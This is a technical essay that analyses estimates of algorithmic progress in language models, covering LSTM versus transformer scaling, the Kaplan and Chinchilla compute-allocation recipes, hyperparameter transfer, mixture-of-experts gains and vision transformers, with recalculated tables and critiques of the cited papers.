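Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as typical of notable models in 2023. The gain at that scale follows from the formula for two power laws given earlier, with the LSTM as the old method and the 2017-style transformer as the new one. If C is the transformer's compute, then

g(C) = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

and the gain is about 1,400×. If C is instead the LSTM's compute, solving for the transformer's compute gives

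f(C) = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.089) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.089) ≈ 0.00080 × C^0.247

and the gain is about 230×. The table gives both versions at several scales, all calculated from the rounded fits:

| Compute C (FLOP) | Gain if C is the transformer's compute | Gain if C is the LSTM's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14× | 7× |
| 10^18 | 62× | 22× |
| 10^20 | 280× | 70× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1,400× | 230× |

The two columns compare the same pair of lines at different levels of loss. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the transformer would reach a reducible loss of about 0.81, and an LSTM would need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. With the same 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the LSTM would reach only about 1.31, which a transformer could match with 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The gain is larger at the lower loss because the lines move apart as loss falls. The lower-loss comparison also relies on a longer extrapolation, to an LSTM run more than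 100 million times larger than any in the experiment.

By Gundlach and colleagues' definition, C should be the LSTM's compute, but their published total seems to use the transformer's. They attribute 352× to switching from the LSTM to a transformer scaled by the rules of 2020, and a further 3.7× to dividing compute better between model size and data. Together these give about 1,300×, close to the 1,400× in the table. Rounding in the published exponents cannot explain the difference from 230×, since even the most favourable unrounded values would raise that figure only to about 400×. The total of 3,360× for all innovations is therefore best read as the extra compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 model. It does not mean that someone training an LSTM with a 2023 budget could have reached the same result with 3,360 times less compute by adopting these innovations.

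Some of the paper's estimates changed more than others between versions. Epoch AI quoted the first version's gains as 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. The latest version gives 7.9× and 29× for transformer runs of about the same size. For 2017 compute, Forethought quoted 91× from an earlier version, and the figure is now 77×. The total for 2023 fell by more, from 6,930× to 3,360×.

### How much depends on the slope

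If the LSTM's line had the same slope as the 2017-style transformer's from 10^16 FLOP onward, the gain would stay at about 7×. The difference between 7× and 1,400× comes entirely from a gap of 0.022 between the two exponents.

Gundlach and colleagues varied the exponent gap by 25% in either direction from the value they measured. They held the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed so that the altered line still matched the experiment there. The total gain, originally 3,360×, then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. A quarter of the exponent gap relative to the modern transformer is only about 0.0065.

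They also changed the exponent while keeping the coefficient in front of C fixed, which gave a range of 17× to 2.16 million×. This range overstates the uncertainty because fixing the coefficient fixes the line's value at one FLOP, so changing the slope also shifts the predicted losses at the compute levels where the experiment measured them. The assumed irreducible loss affected the estimate much less than the slope did.

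The statistical error on the LSTM's exponent is ±0.001, much smaller than 0.0065. But many of the fitted points come from the same training runs and so are not independent, which means the true error is probably larger. Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from the choice of settings, the irreducible loss and the data.

Even the low end of the first range, 485×, is a large gain, and most of the total came from scale-dependent innovations in every case tested. But the test varies the size of the gap while assuming that both lines stay straight. Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that the result "might itself depend on which compute scale we're looking at". He calls the inference from such small runs to 10^23 FLOP, five orders of magnitude away, a heroic extrapolation, and he does not want to rely too heavily on one paper. He still thinks the result supports scale dependence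 quite a bit, partly because earlier evidence has long shown that some designs scale better than others. Forethought is more confident and calls the result good evidence for scale dependence.

Larger runs would be the obvious way to check whether the advantage grows with compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which date from 2017, and Ho reports that the project was short of compute.

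### Whether the LSTM was a fair baseline

Gundlach and colleagues found a scaling exponent of 0.093 for the transformer. They point out that Porian and colleagues, using the same tokenizer and similar data, found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. The LSTM's exponent has no such check, because Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how LSTMs scale. They also note that the field took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that a similar effort might improve the LSTM.

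The most questionable choice is the LSTM's single layer. Gundlach and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found one layer competitive at about 10 million parameters, and because a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size in their own tests and had a shallower slope. But a one-layer network can grow only by becoming wider. At the largest width, 384 units, the table for the 50,257-token vocabulary takes up about 19.3 million of the LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, and the recurrent layer takes up about 1.2 million. In the largest transformer, the vocabulary table takes up less than half of the parameters. The LSTM's measured slope therefore largely describes a network that uses most of its compute to choose among tokens and very little to process the text.

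At 2023 compute, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the LSTM would have about 10 billion parameters. With a single layer, it would be roughly 33,000 units wide. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs work best with one layer for every 256 units of width, which would give the same network about 27 layers of some 6,800 units each. Nobody knows whether such an LSTM would train well, but a developer with that budget would hardly have chosen a single layer.

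The short sequences could bias the result in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs match transformers on early tokens but fall behind on later ones, so the 128-token limit probably favors the LSTM, and longer texts might widen the gap. But the training procedure traced each of the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, which did little to teach it to retain information for longer. That setting comes from the 2017 recipe, which was developed on much smaller datasets.

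Tuning is another possible source of error. The trial runs for choosing the learning rate were 20 times shorter than a normal run, and the best rate for a short run can be wrong for a long one. If that error grows with model size in one design but not in the other, it changes the slope. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how much settings can matter. Researchers long thought an older optimizer was unsuited to transformers, but a recent study nearly closed the gap by using the right settings.

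These objections make the size of the LSTM's disadvantage at 10^22 FLOP very uncertain. They cast less doubt on the claim that the disadvantage grows, because the speech experiment showed the same pattern with different data, a different kind of loss and LSTMs of more than one layer. The growth was slower for speech, where the exponents imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.5, compared with 2.1 for the text models.

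### Redesigned recurrent networks

The LSTM is a recurrent network, meaning it carries a state forward from one token to the next. If recurrence itself caused the shallow slope, newer recurrent networks should have it too.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, tested one of them, the xLSTM, at far larger scales. The group includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and several members work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM. The xLSTM they tested replaces the LSTM's cell with one that can be trained in parallel, and alternates these cells with feedforward layers like those in transformers. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget.

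The slopes were almost the same. With 22 training tokens per parameter, close to the most efficient ratio for transformers, the exponent was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM. At higher ratios the two differed by 0.001 or 0.002. Beck and colleagues fitted these power laws without subtracting an irreducible loss, so the exponents can be compared with each other but not with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Taken at face value, they mean the transformer gains on the xLSTM by 5% to 16% in compute for every tenfold increase in scale. The one-layer LSTM fell behind by more than 100% per tenfold increase.

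The xLSTM's lower loss depends partly on the length of the texts. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the length, while the xLSTM's grows in proportion to the length. Most of these runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, 64 times longer than in the LSTM experiment. When Beck and colleagues compared the best models for each compute budget, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had about the same loss. But the xLSTM used less compute at a given size, so the same budget allowed a larger model with lower loss. This advantage grew with the length of the text.

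The researchers adapted their training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model and used it for both designs, which may also have favoured the xLSTM. The comparison covers only loss, not performance on practical tasks.

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple stayed closer to the original LSTM in *ParaRNN* (2025). They found a way to train such networks in parallel, which is difficult because each state depends on the one before. They treated all the states in a sequence as the unknowns of one large system of equations, started from a guess, and corrected every state at once. Three rounds of correction were enough. To reduce the computation, they simplified the LSTM so that each number in its state depends on its own previous value but not on those of the others. They then replaced attention with this cell in a transformer-like network with 24 to 32 layers.

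They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a lower value is better. The compute column below uses the 6ND estimate and leaves out the extra work of the correction rounds:

| Model size | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Perplexity, redesigned LSTM | Perplexity, transformer | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 2.6 × 10^19 | 18.40 | 17.00 | +0.079 |
| 1 billion | 2.5 × 10^20 | 13.11 | 12.90 | +0.016 |
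| 2.9 billion | 1.0 × 10^21 | 10.87 | 10.97 | −0.009 |
| 7 billion | 5.6 × 10^21 | 9.16 | 9.55 | −0.042 |

Here the recurrent network starts behind the transformer and overtakes it as scale increases, the reverse of the pattern in the smaller experiments. Fits by Gundlach and colleagues imply that, at 7 billion parameters, a one-layer LSTM would need about 1,000 times as much compute to match the transformer.

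The redesigned LSTM's lead at 7 billion parameters is small. The difference of 0.042 in loss is about what the transformer would gain from 1.7 times as much compute, judging by its improvement between the last two sizes, and each training step of the LSTM took 38% longer. Danieli and colleagues note that their recurrent models trained more smoothly than the baselines, so the largest transformer may not have reached its best performance. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, that transformer scored 61% and the redesigned LSTM 58%. With four sizes and one run reported for each, the results only suggest that the LSTM overtakes the transformer, but they are strong evidence against the transformer having a compute advantage of hundreds or thousands of times.

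A recurrent network, then, need not have a shallow slope. *M²RNN* (2026) attributes the older designs' weakness largely to the size of their state. An LSTM's state is a list of d numbers, and the table of weights that updates it has d × d entries, so doubling the state quadruples the table. Newer recurrent designs, such as the xLSTM, store a matrix of numbers for the same number of parameters. This would explain why a one-layer LSTM gains so little from being made larger. The explanation fits the Apple result less well, because the redesigned LSTM still stores only lists of numbers, although it has up to 32 layers of them and needs much less computation to update each one.

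The older LSTM is still a legitimate reference algorithm for measuring historical progress, because it is what developers had before 2017. But the redesigned networks borrow much from the transformer, including its deep stack of layers and the feedforward layers between them. Their success suggests that part of the gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer came from these components rather than from attention. It also makes the extrapolated figures look more like an upper limit on what the field would have lost without attention, since developers with 2023 budgets would have had strong reason to improve the LSTM instead of enlarging it unchanged.

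## How much was gained by dividing compute better between model size and data?

The other scale-dependent innovation that Gundlach and colleagues count is a change in how developers divide training compute between model size and data, not in the network itself. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget C has to train a larger model on less text. A model that is too small cannot capture all the patterns in its data, while one that is too large runs out of compute before it has learned what it could.

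In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into model size. In their recipe, model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of training text D grows as C^0.27, so ten times the compute means training a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that N and D should grow at about the same rate, or about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They estimated the exponent for N in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

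Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with about the same compute, divided differently between model size and data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad test of academic subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Some of the improvement had other causes, since Chinchilla was also trained with a better optimizer and with its parameters stored more precisely.

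### Calculating the gain

The third of these estimates comes from fitting the scaling law introduced earlier, which adds a penalty for limited model size and a penalty for limited data to the irreducible loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a given C, the best split is the one at which a 1% increase in N lowers the loss as much as a 1% increase in D. Along this best line the reducible loss R falls as C^(−0.154), so the compute needed to reach a given R is

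C_best = 5.4 × 10^19 / R^6.5

Gundlach and colleagues use this to work out what the 2020 recipe costs. They write the recipe as

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

Putting these into the loss formula gives the reducible loss of a developer who follows the recipe:

R = 28,738 × C^(−0.2482) + 20.34 × C^(−0.0756)

The gain from switching is C divided by the compute that the best split needs for the same loss:

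M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) × C × [28,738 × C^(−0.2482) + 20.34 × C^(−0.0756)]^6.512

| Budget C (FLOP) | Parameters, 2020 recipe | Tokens, 2020 recipe | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2× |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7× |
| 10^23 | 220 billion | 75 billion | 7× |
| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 46× |

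The two terms in the brackets show why the gain grows even though the architecture stays the same. Under the 2020 recipe, the size penalty shrinks quickly as compute increases, but the data penalty shrinks very slowly because the amount of text hardly grows. The data penalty makes up two thirds of the reducible loss at 10^20 FLOP and 94% at 10^25. At that point, the recipe still puts nearly all the extra compute into enlarging the model, although the size penalty is already almost zero.

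The 2020 recipe's loss follows a curve that touches the best line at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP and moves away from it on both sides. Below that point, the recipe makes models slightly too small. The LSTM case was different because it compared two straight lines, one steeper than the other. Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler power law for large budgets, but it leaves out the size penalty and gives a gain of only 3× at 10^23 FLOP, less than half the correct value.

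In the table, C is the compute budget of the run that follows the old recipe. An old-recipe run would need about 7 times as much compute, not 3.7 times, to match a well-balanced run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

### How firm the numbers are

The constants in the loss formula are themselves slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the original charts and repeated the fit. They found that the published formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicts both the 20 that Chinchilla used and the other two estimates. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed, and rounding the constants made the errors worse. The new fit is

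L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and implies about 20 tokens per parameter. With these constants, the gain from switching falls to 2.4× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 3.9× at 10^23 and 17× at 10^25.

The early stop also explains why the original paper gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the third estimate of the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more exact reading of the chart. It found a range more than forty times wider, centred on about 0.50, so the advice to scale model size and data equally still holds.

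The 2020 recipe can also be read in more than one way. For 10^21 FLOP, the formula above gives 7.7 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues got 4.68 billion from the same recipe. The formula gives the lower figure for half the budget. That makes sense if C counts the compute used when training in large batches, which Kaplan and colleagues put at twice the minimum. (A batch is the text a model processes between two adjustments of its parameters.) Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of about 4.68 billion parameters and one of 2.8 billion with 10^21 FLOP each, and the smaller one did better.

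With the lower reading and the corrected constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP falls from 3.7× to about 1.5×. The gain still grows with scale, reaching nearly 8× at 10^25 FLOP, but it is a much smaller part of historical progress than the original figure implied.

### Why small experiments gave the wrong recipe

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion, not counting the vocabulary table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) shows that leaving out this table distorts the exponent at small sizes. By the paper's formula, a network with one million other parameters has a table of about 4.7 million, and one with ten million has a table of about 10 million. So when the part outside the table grows tenfold, the whole model grows only 3.5 times. If the best total size grows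 in step with the data, the part outside the table therefore seems to grow much faster than the data.

To test this, Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla loss formula, which implies an exponent near 0.5, and simulated training runs at the model sizes used in 2020. When they left the vocabulary table out of the parameter count, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 of the 2020 recipe. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 without the table.

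Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 experiment with larger models, of 5 to 901 million parameters, and corrected one problem at a time. They started from the raw 2020 exponent of 0.88, which the original paper had lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size. On one of their two datasets, the exponent moved as follows:

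| Procedure | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 procedure | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate over the course of each run | 0.57 |
| Keep the learning rate constant, but tune it, the batch size and an optimizer setting for each model size | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and in the smallest models it accounts for most of the compute. The 2020 procedure used the same warmup for every model, raising the learning rate gradually over about the first 1.6 billion tokens of training. Small models needed extra text to complete the warmup, which made small budgets seem to require more data than they did. The fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because the smallest models finished training after only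 a few hundred weight updates.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed a learning-rate schedule that did not match the length of each run, but both later studies found that this mismatch had little effect on the exponent.

All these distortions fade as models grow, because the vocabulary table and last layer become a small share of the model and a fixed warmup becomes a small share of the run. But the distortions had changed the slope of the line that developers extrapolated to large runs. The recipe was close to the best one within the range of the small experiments, so the error barely showed in the loss.

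Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their trends could not continue. At around 10^12 parameters and 10^4 petaflop/s-days (about 9 × 10^23 FLOP), their formula predicted a lower loss than the slowly growing data could support. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away and speculated that it might mark the best performance a transformer could reach. Gopher used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly two-thirds of that compute.

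*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction came only in 2022 because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding the error took a very expensive series of runs. The first reason fits the calculated gains. The second is weaker in hindsight, since Porian and colleagues' smaller experiments each used about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one four-thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute, although the researchers already knew which answer to look for.

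### What developers actually did

A developer who never used the 2020 recipe gained nothing by abandoning it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which recipe many developers followed, and that their calculation is therefore not causal evidence. The sizes of some well-known models suggest that developers leaned in the recipe's direction without following it exactly. The last two columns below apply both versions of the loss formula to each model's actual size and data:

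| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameters under the 2020 recipe | Gain from rebalancing, original constants | Gain from rebalancing, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 510 billion | 3.0× | 1.6× |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 720 billion | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 1.1 trillion | 6.3× | 3.0× |

At GPT-3's budget, strictly following the recipe would have made the gain about 11× with the original constants, rather than 3×. The real models were smaller than the recipe called for, even on the lower reading. However, their developers kept the training text near 300 billion tokens as the models grew, so the efficiency loss still increased with scale.

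Since then, many developers have trained models on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers also pay to run the model, and a smaller model costs less to run per token. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) includes this cost and finds that a smaller model trained for longer is the better choice when the model will be used heavily. In its experiments, models kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

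The corrected formula shows how much extra training compute this takes. At 200 tokens per parameter, 10^23 FLOP trains a model of about 9 billion parameters. A 23-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter would reach the same loss with 1.6 times less training compute. The smaller model therefore loses about as much training efficiency as GPT-3 did by having too little data, but it needs about 2.5 times less compute to process each token. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, training takes nearly six times as much compute as reaching the same loss at about 20. The gap may be larger in practice, because *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* finds that formulas of this kind overestimate the benefit of extra data in such long runs.

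The gain from rebalancing does not carry over directly to today's models. A measure that counts only training compute makes a deliberately overtrained model look inefficient, even if that model costs the least to train and run over its lifetime.

### Carrying learning rates from small models to large ones

The best learning rate also changes with model size. Developers can find it by trial and error for a small model, but *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that this becomes too expensive for the largest models. Developers therefore tune a small model and use a rule to convert its settings for a large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer.

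*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) describes setting the learning rate for a network of width n to η × n^(−a), where a scaling rule supplies a and the developer finds η on a narrow network. The best-known rule, μP, also adjusts other parts of the network so that the best η stays nearly the same as the width grows. *μpscaling small models* (2026) applies μP to widening networks that are already trained, and finds that learning rates tuned on a small system transfer reliably to much larger ones. Researchers still understand little about why transfer works so well.

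The compute saved on trial runs grows with the size of the final model. Twenty full-size trials would raise total compute to 21 times that of the final run, while twenty trials on a model that takes a thousandth of the compute would add only 2%. An ordinary compute-equivalent gain excludes this saving because it covers only the final run.

A developer without a transfer rule would probably guess the settings and get a somewhat worse model. It is not clear that guessing does more harm at larger scale. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, tuning the batch size, learning rate and optimizer lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets but made little difference at the largest, about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The case for a scale-dependent gain therefore rests more on the compute needed to search for settings than on the benefit of perfect settings.

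*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends hyperparameter transfer beyond width to deeper networks, larger batches and longer training, and lets different parts of the network have their own learning rates. These separate rates beat a single rate at every model size tested. Reusing a learning rate from a 58-million-parameter model on larger models hurt performance only slightly. But the best rate changed when training ran for more steps, so it needs a further correction.

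*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out that μP does not directly cover larger datasets. This matters for anyone who follows the Chinchilla recipe, because it trains larger models on more text. The paper proposes transferring an "effective" learning rate instead, which also accounts for weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the parameters during training.

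## Which other innovations gain from scale, and which do not?

The transformer and the better split between model size and data are two of many changes since 2012. Researchers have measured dozens of others, but usually at one scale, which shows how large a gain is but not how it changes with compute. Where they tested several scales, some gains grew with compute, many stayed roughly level, and a few shrank or became losses.

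### Parts of the transformer recipe

Gundlach and colleagues tested the smaller changes one at a time on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced a single component, tried a few learning rates, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
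| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Best learning-rate schedule instead of the worst of three | under 1.05× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD | 1.67× |

The activation function is the non-linear function inside each layer, the position encoding marks each token's position in the text, and normalization rescales the numbers that pass between layers. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) applies one learning rate to every parameter, while AdamW adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

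No single change saves as much as half the compute. In the scaling runs described earlier, the modern and 2017-style transformers had nearly the same slope, which suggests that these gains stay about the same as scale increases. But even the small difference in slope, if real, would nearly double the modern version's advantage between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. The runs also changed four components at once, so a gain that grows with scale could be offset by one that shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues infer that no single component shifts the exponent much, but they tested only the optimizer separately at several scales.

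Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same slope with SGD as with AdamW, although the SGD runs were less stable and their curve bends slightly at the small end. They also expect the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on text length, and their sequences were only 128 tokens long.

### Whether small gains multiply

If the gains in the table were independent, their product would equal the combined gain. For the four refinements that separate the modern transformer from the 2017-style one, the product is 3.55×, but together they saved only 1.33×. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product is 21.7× and the measured gain is 7.9×. Both comparisons reflect the same shortfall, because the longer path includes the four refinements and both products are too high by a factor of about 2.7. The step from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer adds no further shortfall.

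Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a recipe come to depend on each other. They compare the tests to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Removing one part from a finished recipe would then hurt performance more than adding that part originally helped.

Some of the shortfall may come from differences in measurement. The combined figures come from lines fitted to whole families of models, while the single-component tests used one small model. When Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the combined gain of the four refinements from individual training curves, they got 2.7×, much closer to 3.55×.

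Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found gains that nearly multiply. They call scale-invariant innovations compute-independent and scale-dependent ones compute-dependent. To test this division, they trained GPT-2-style transformers with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured the gain as the number of steps the unmodified model took, divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the same loss. When a modified model never reached that loss, they used its best loss as the target.

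| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention does the same calculation while moving less data inside the chip, so it saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention shares some of the attention calculation between parallel parts of the network, which mainly saves memory when the finished model runs. Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens.

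In the smaller model, the three helpful changes together gave a gain of 3.48×, just below the 3.65× product of their individual gains. Whether gains multiply therefore seems to depend on which changes developers combine and how researchers measure the gains.

Sanderson and colleagues consider their framework confirmed because the first three changes helped at both sizes, while the last two went from harmful to neutral. But the combined gain of the changes that are supposed to help equally at every scale fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. The last two entries in the right-hand column are also inconsistent with the losses reported beside them. At 110 million parameters, multi-query and sparse attention both ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.535 and 3.418 against 3.542), so by the paper's own definition their gains should be at least 1, and their recovery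 may be larger than the table suggests. With only two sizes, so close together, neither the fall nor the recovery is good evidence of a trend.

They also consider factors outside training when they call a method compute-dependent. They classify multi-query attention this way partly because saving memory matters more in large, heavily used models. This benefit does grow with scale, but a compute-equivalent gain does not measure it.

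Some modern methods also improve networks far smaller than any of these. In *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022), Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. It had about 10,000 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images. He changed the optimizer, loss function and activation function and added two techniques to reduce memorization, which cut the error rate from 4.1% to 1.6% without a larger network or new images. He also trained the network for longer, so the improvement does not show directly how much compute the new methods would save.

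### Mixture of experts

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts replaces some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The compute per token depends on the parameters used for that token, but the model can store what it learns in all its parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues did not train such models. They estimated a gain of at most 2× from earlier studies and assumed it stays constant as compute grows, making it the largest constant gain in their total. Forethought objects that the gain is probably larger and rises with compute.

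In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) estimate that the advantage of mixtures of experts over dense transformers grows with compute. By their fit, the best mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense transformer trained with 20 times as much, and beyond 10^25 FLOP the factor exceeds 40. They trained over 100 models with up to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens, and divided the usual experts into smaller ones so that the router could combine more of them with about the same compute. Their results dispute the 2022 conclusion of Clark and colleagues that mixtures of experts are more efficient only up to a certain model size.

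The fitted formulas show where the growth comes from:

dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

mixture of experts: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, though N leaves out the vocabulary table, and G is how finely the experts are divided. As N grows, the penalty for limited size falls slightly more slowly in the mixture of experts than in a dense model. As D grows, the penalty for limited data falls faster. The mixture's lead in loss therefore narrows if models grow while the data stay fixed. Clark and colleagues, who trained every model on 130 billion tokens, also found a narrowing lead. If the data grow as well, the mixture's lead in compute widens, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

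A rise from 20× to 40× over five orders of magnitude of compute is also slow, at about 15% per tenfold increase. In the LSTM experiment, the transformer's gain more than doubled with each tenfold increase. The 20× to 40× gain therefore differs from the flat 2× mostly in its size rather than its growth.

The 40× figure deserves little confidence. By the usual estimate, none of the runs used more than about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. The fitted irreducible loss, which is the lowest loss any model could reach, is also only 0.47, far below the 1.7 to 2.0 found in other studies of web text. At 10^25 FLOP the formula predicts a total loss of about 1.45 for the mixture of experts, which is below that range too.

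*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller figure, from experiments on larger models. The team, at Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The gain rose as a power law in compute and was larger when a smaller share of the experts ran for each token. For a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, the team predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP.

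They then trained one such mixture-of-experts model, with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, and the mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This strongly supports the size of the gain, at least for models trained on that much text, but a single pair of models cannot show that the gain grows with scale.

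The comparison doesn't account for memory, and the mixture of experts has to store almost three times as many parameters as the dense model. Li and colleagues removed that advantage in *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?* (2025) by giving both designs the same total parameters, training compute and data. The mixture of experts still performed better when the share of active parameters was right, and the best share stayed about the same across model sizes. Because a mixture of experts uses less compute per token, it has to train on more tokens to use the same compute budget, which can mean repeating some of the text. Gundlach and colleagues cite this study among those that suggest a gain of around 2×.

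Sanderson and colleagues use published results to estimate a 7× to 11× gain from mixture of experts. The upper figure comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, with those used to train the dense Llama 3.1 405B, so it includes the effects of every other difference between the two models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not the exponents.

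Recent designs probably gain well over 2× at large scale, and the gain plausibly grows slowly with compute. Replacing the 2× with 7× would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2023 from 3,360× to about 11,800×. They anticipate this objection and answer that the better recipes for scaling the number of experts came after the period they study.

### Image networks and changing rankings

In computer vision, the comparable switch is from convolutional networks to vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, treats them as tokens and has to learn such regularities from the data.

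Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this design in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). When trained on the standard ImageNet set of 1.3 million images, their transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 300 million images, the transformers scored higher, and they needed roughly a quarter to half the compute to reach the same accuracy. For this design, the amount of data matters at least as much as the amount of compute.

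Vision transformers' lead over convolutional networks may not have been permanent. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues trained an improved convolutional network on about four billion images. After further training on ImageNet, it matched the published results of vision transformers with similar compute budgets. Like the LSTM, the convolutional network had looked unable to scale but did much better once researchers modernized it.

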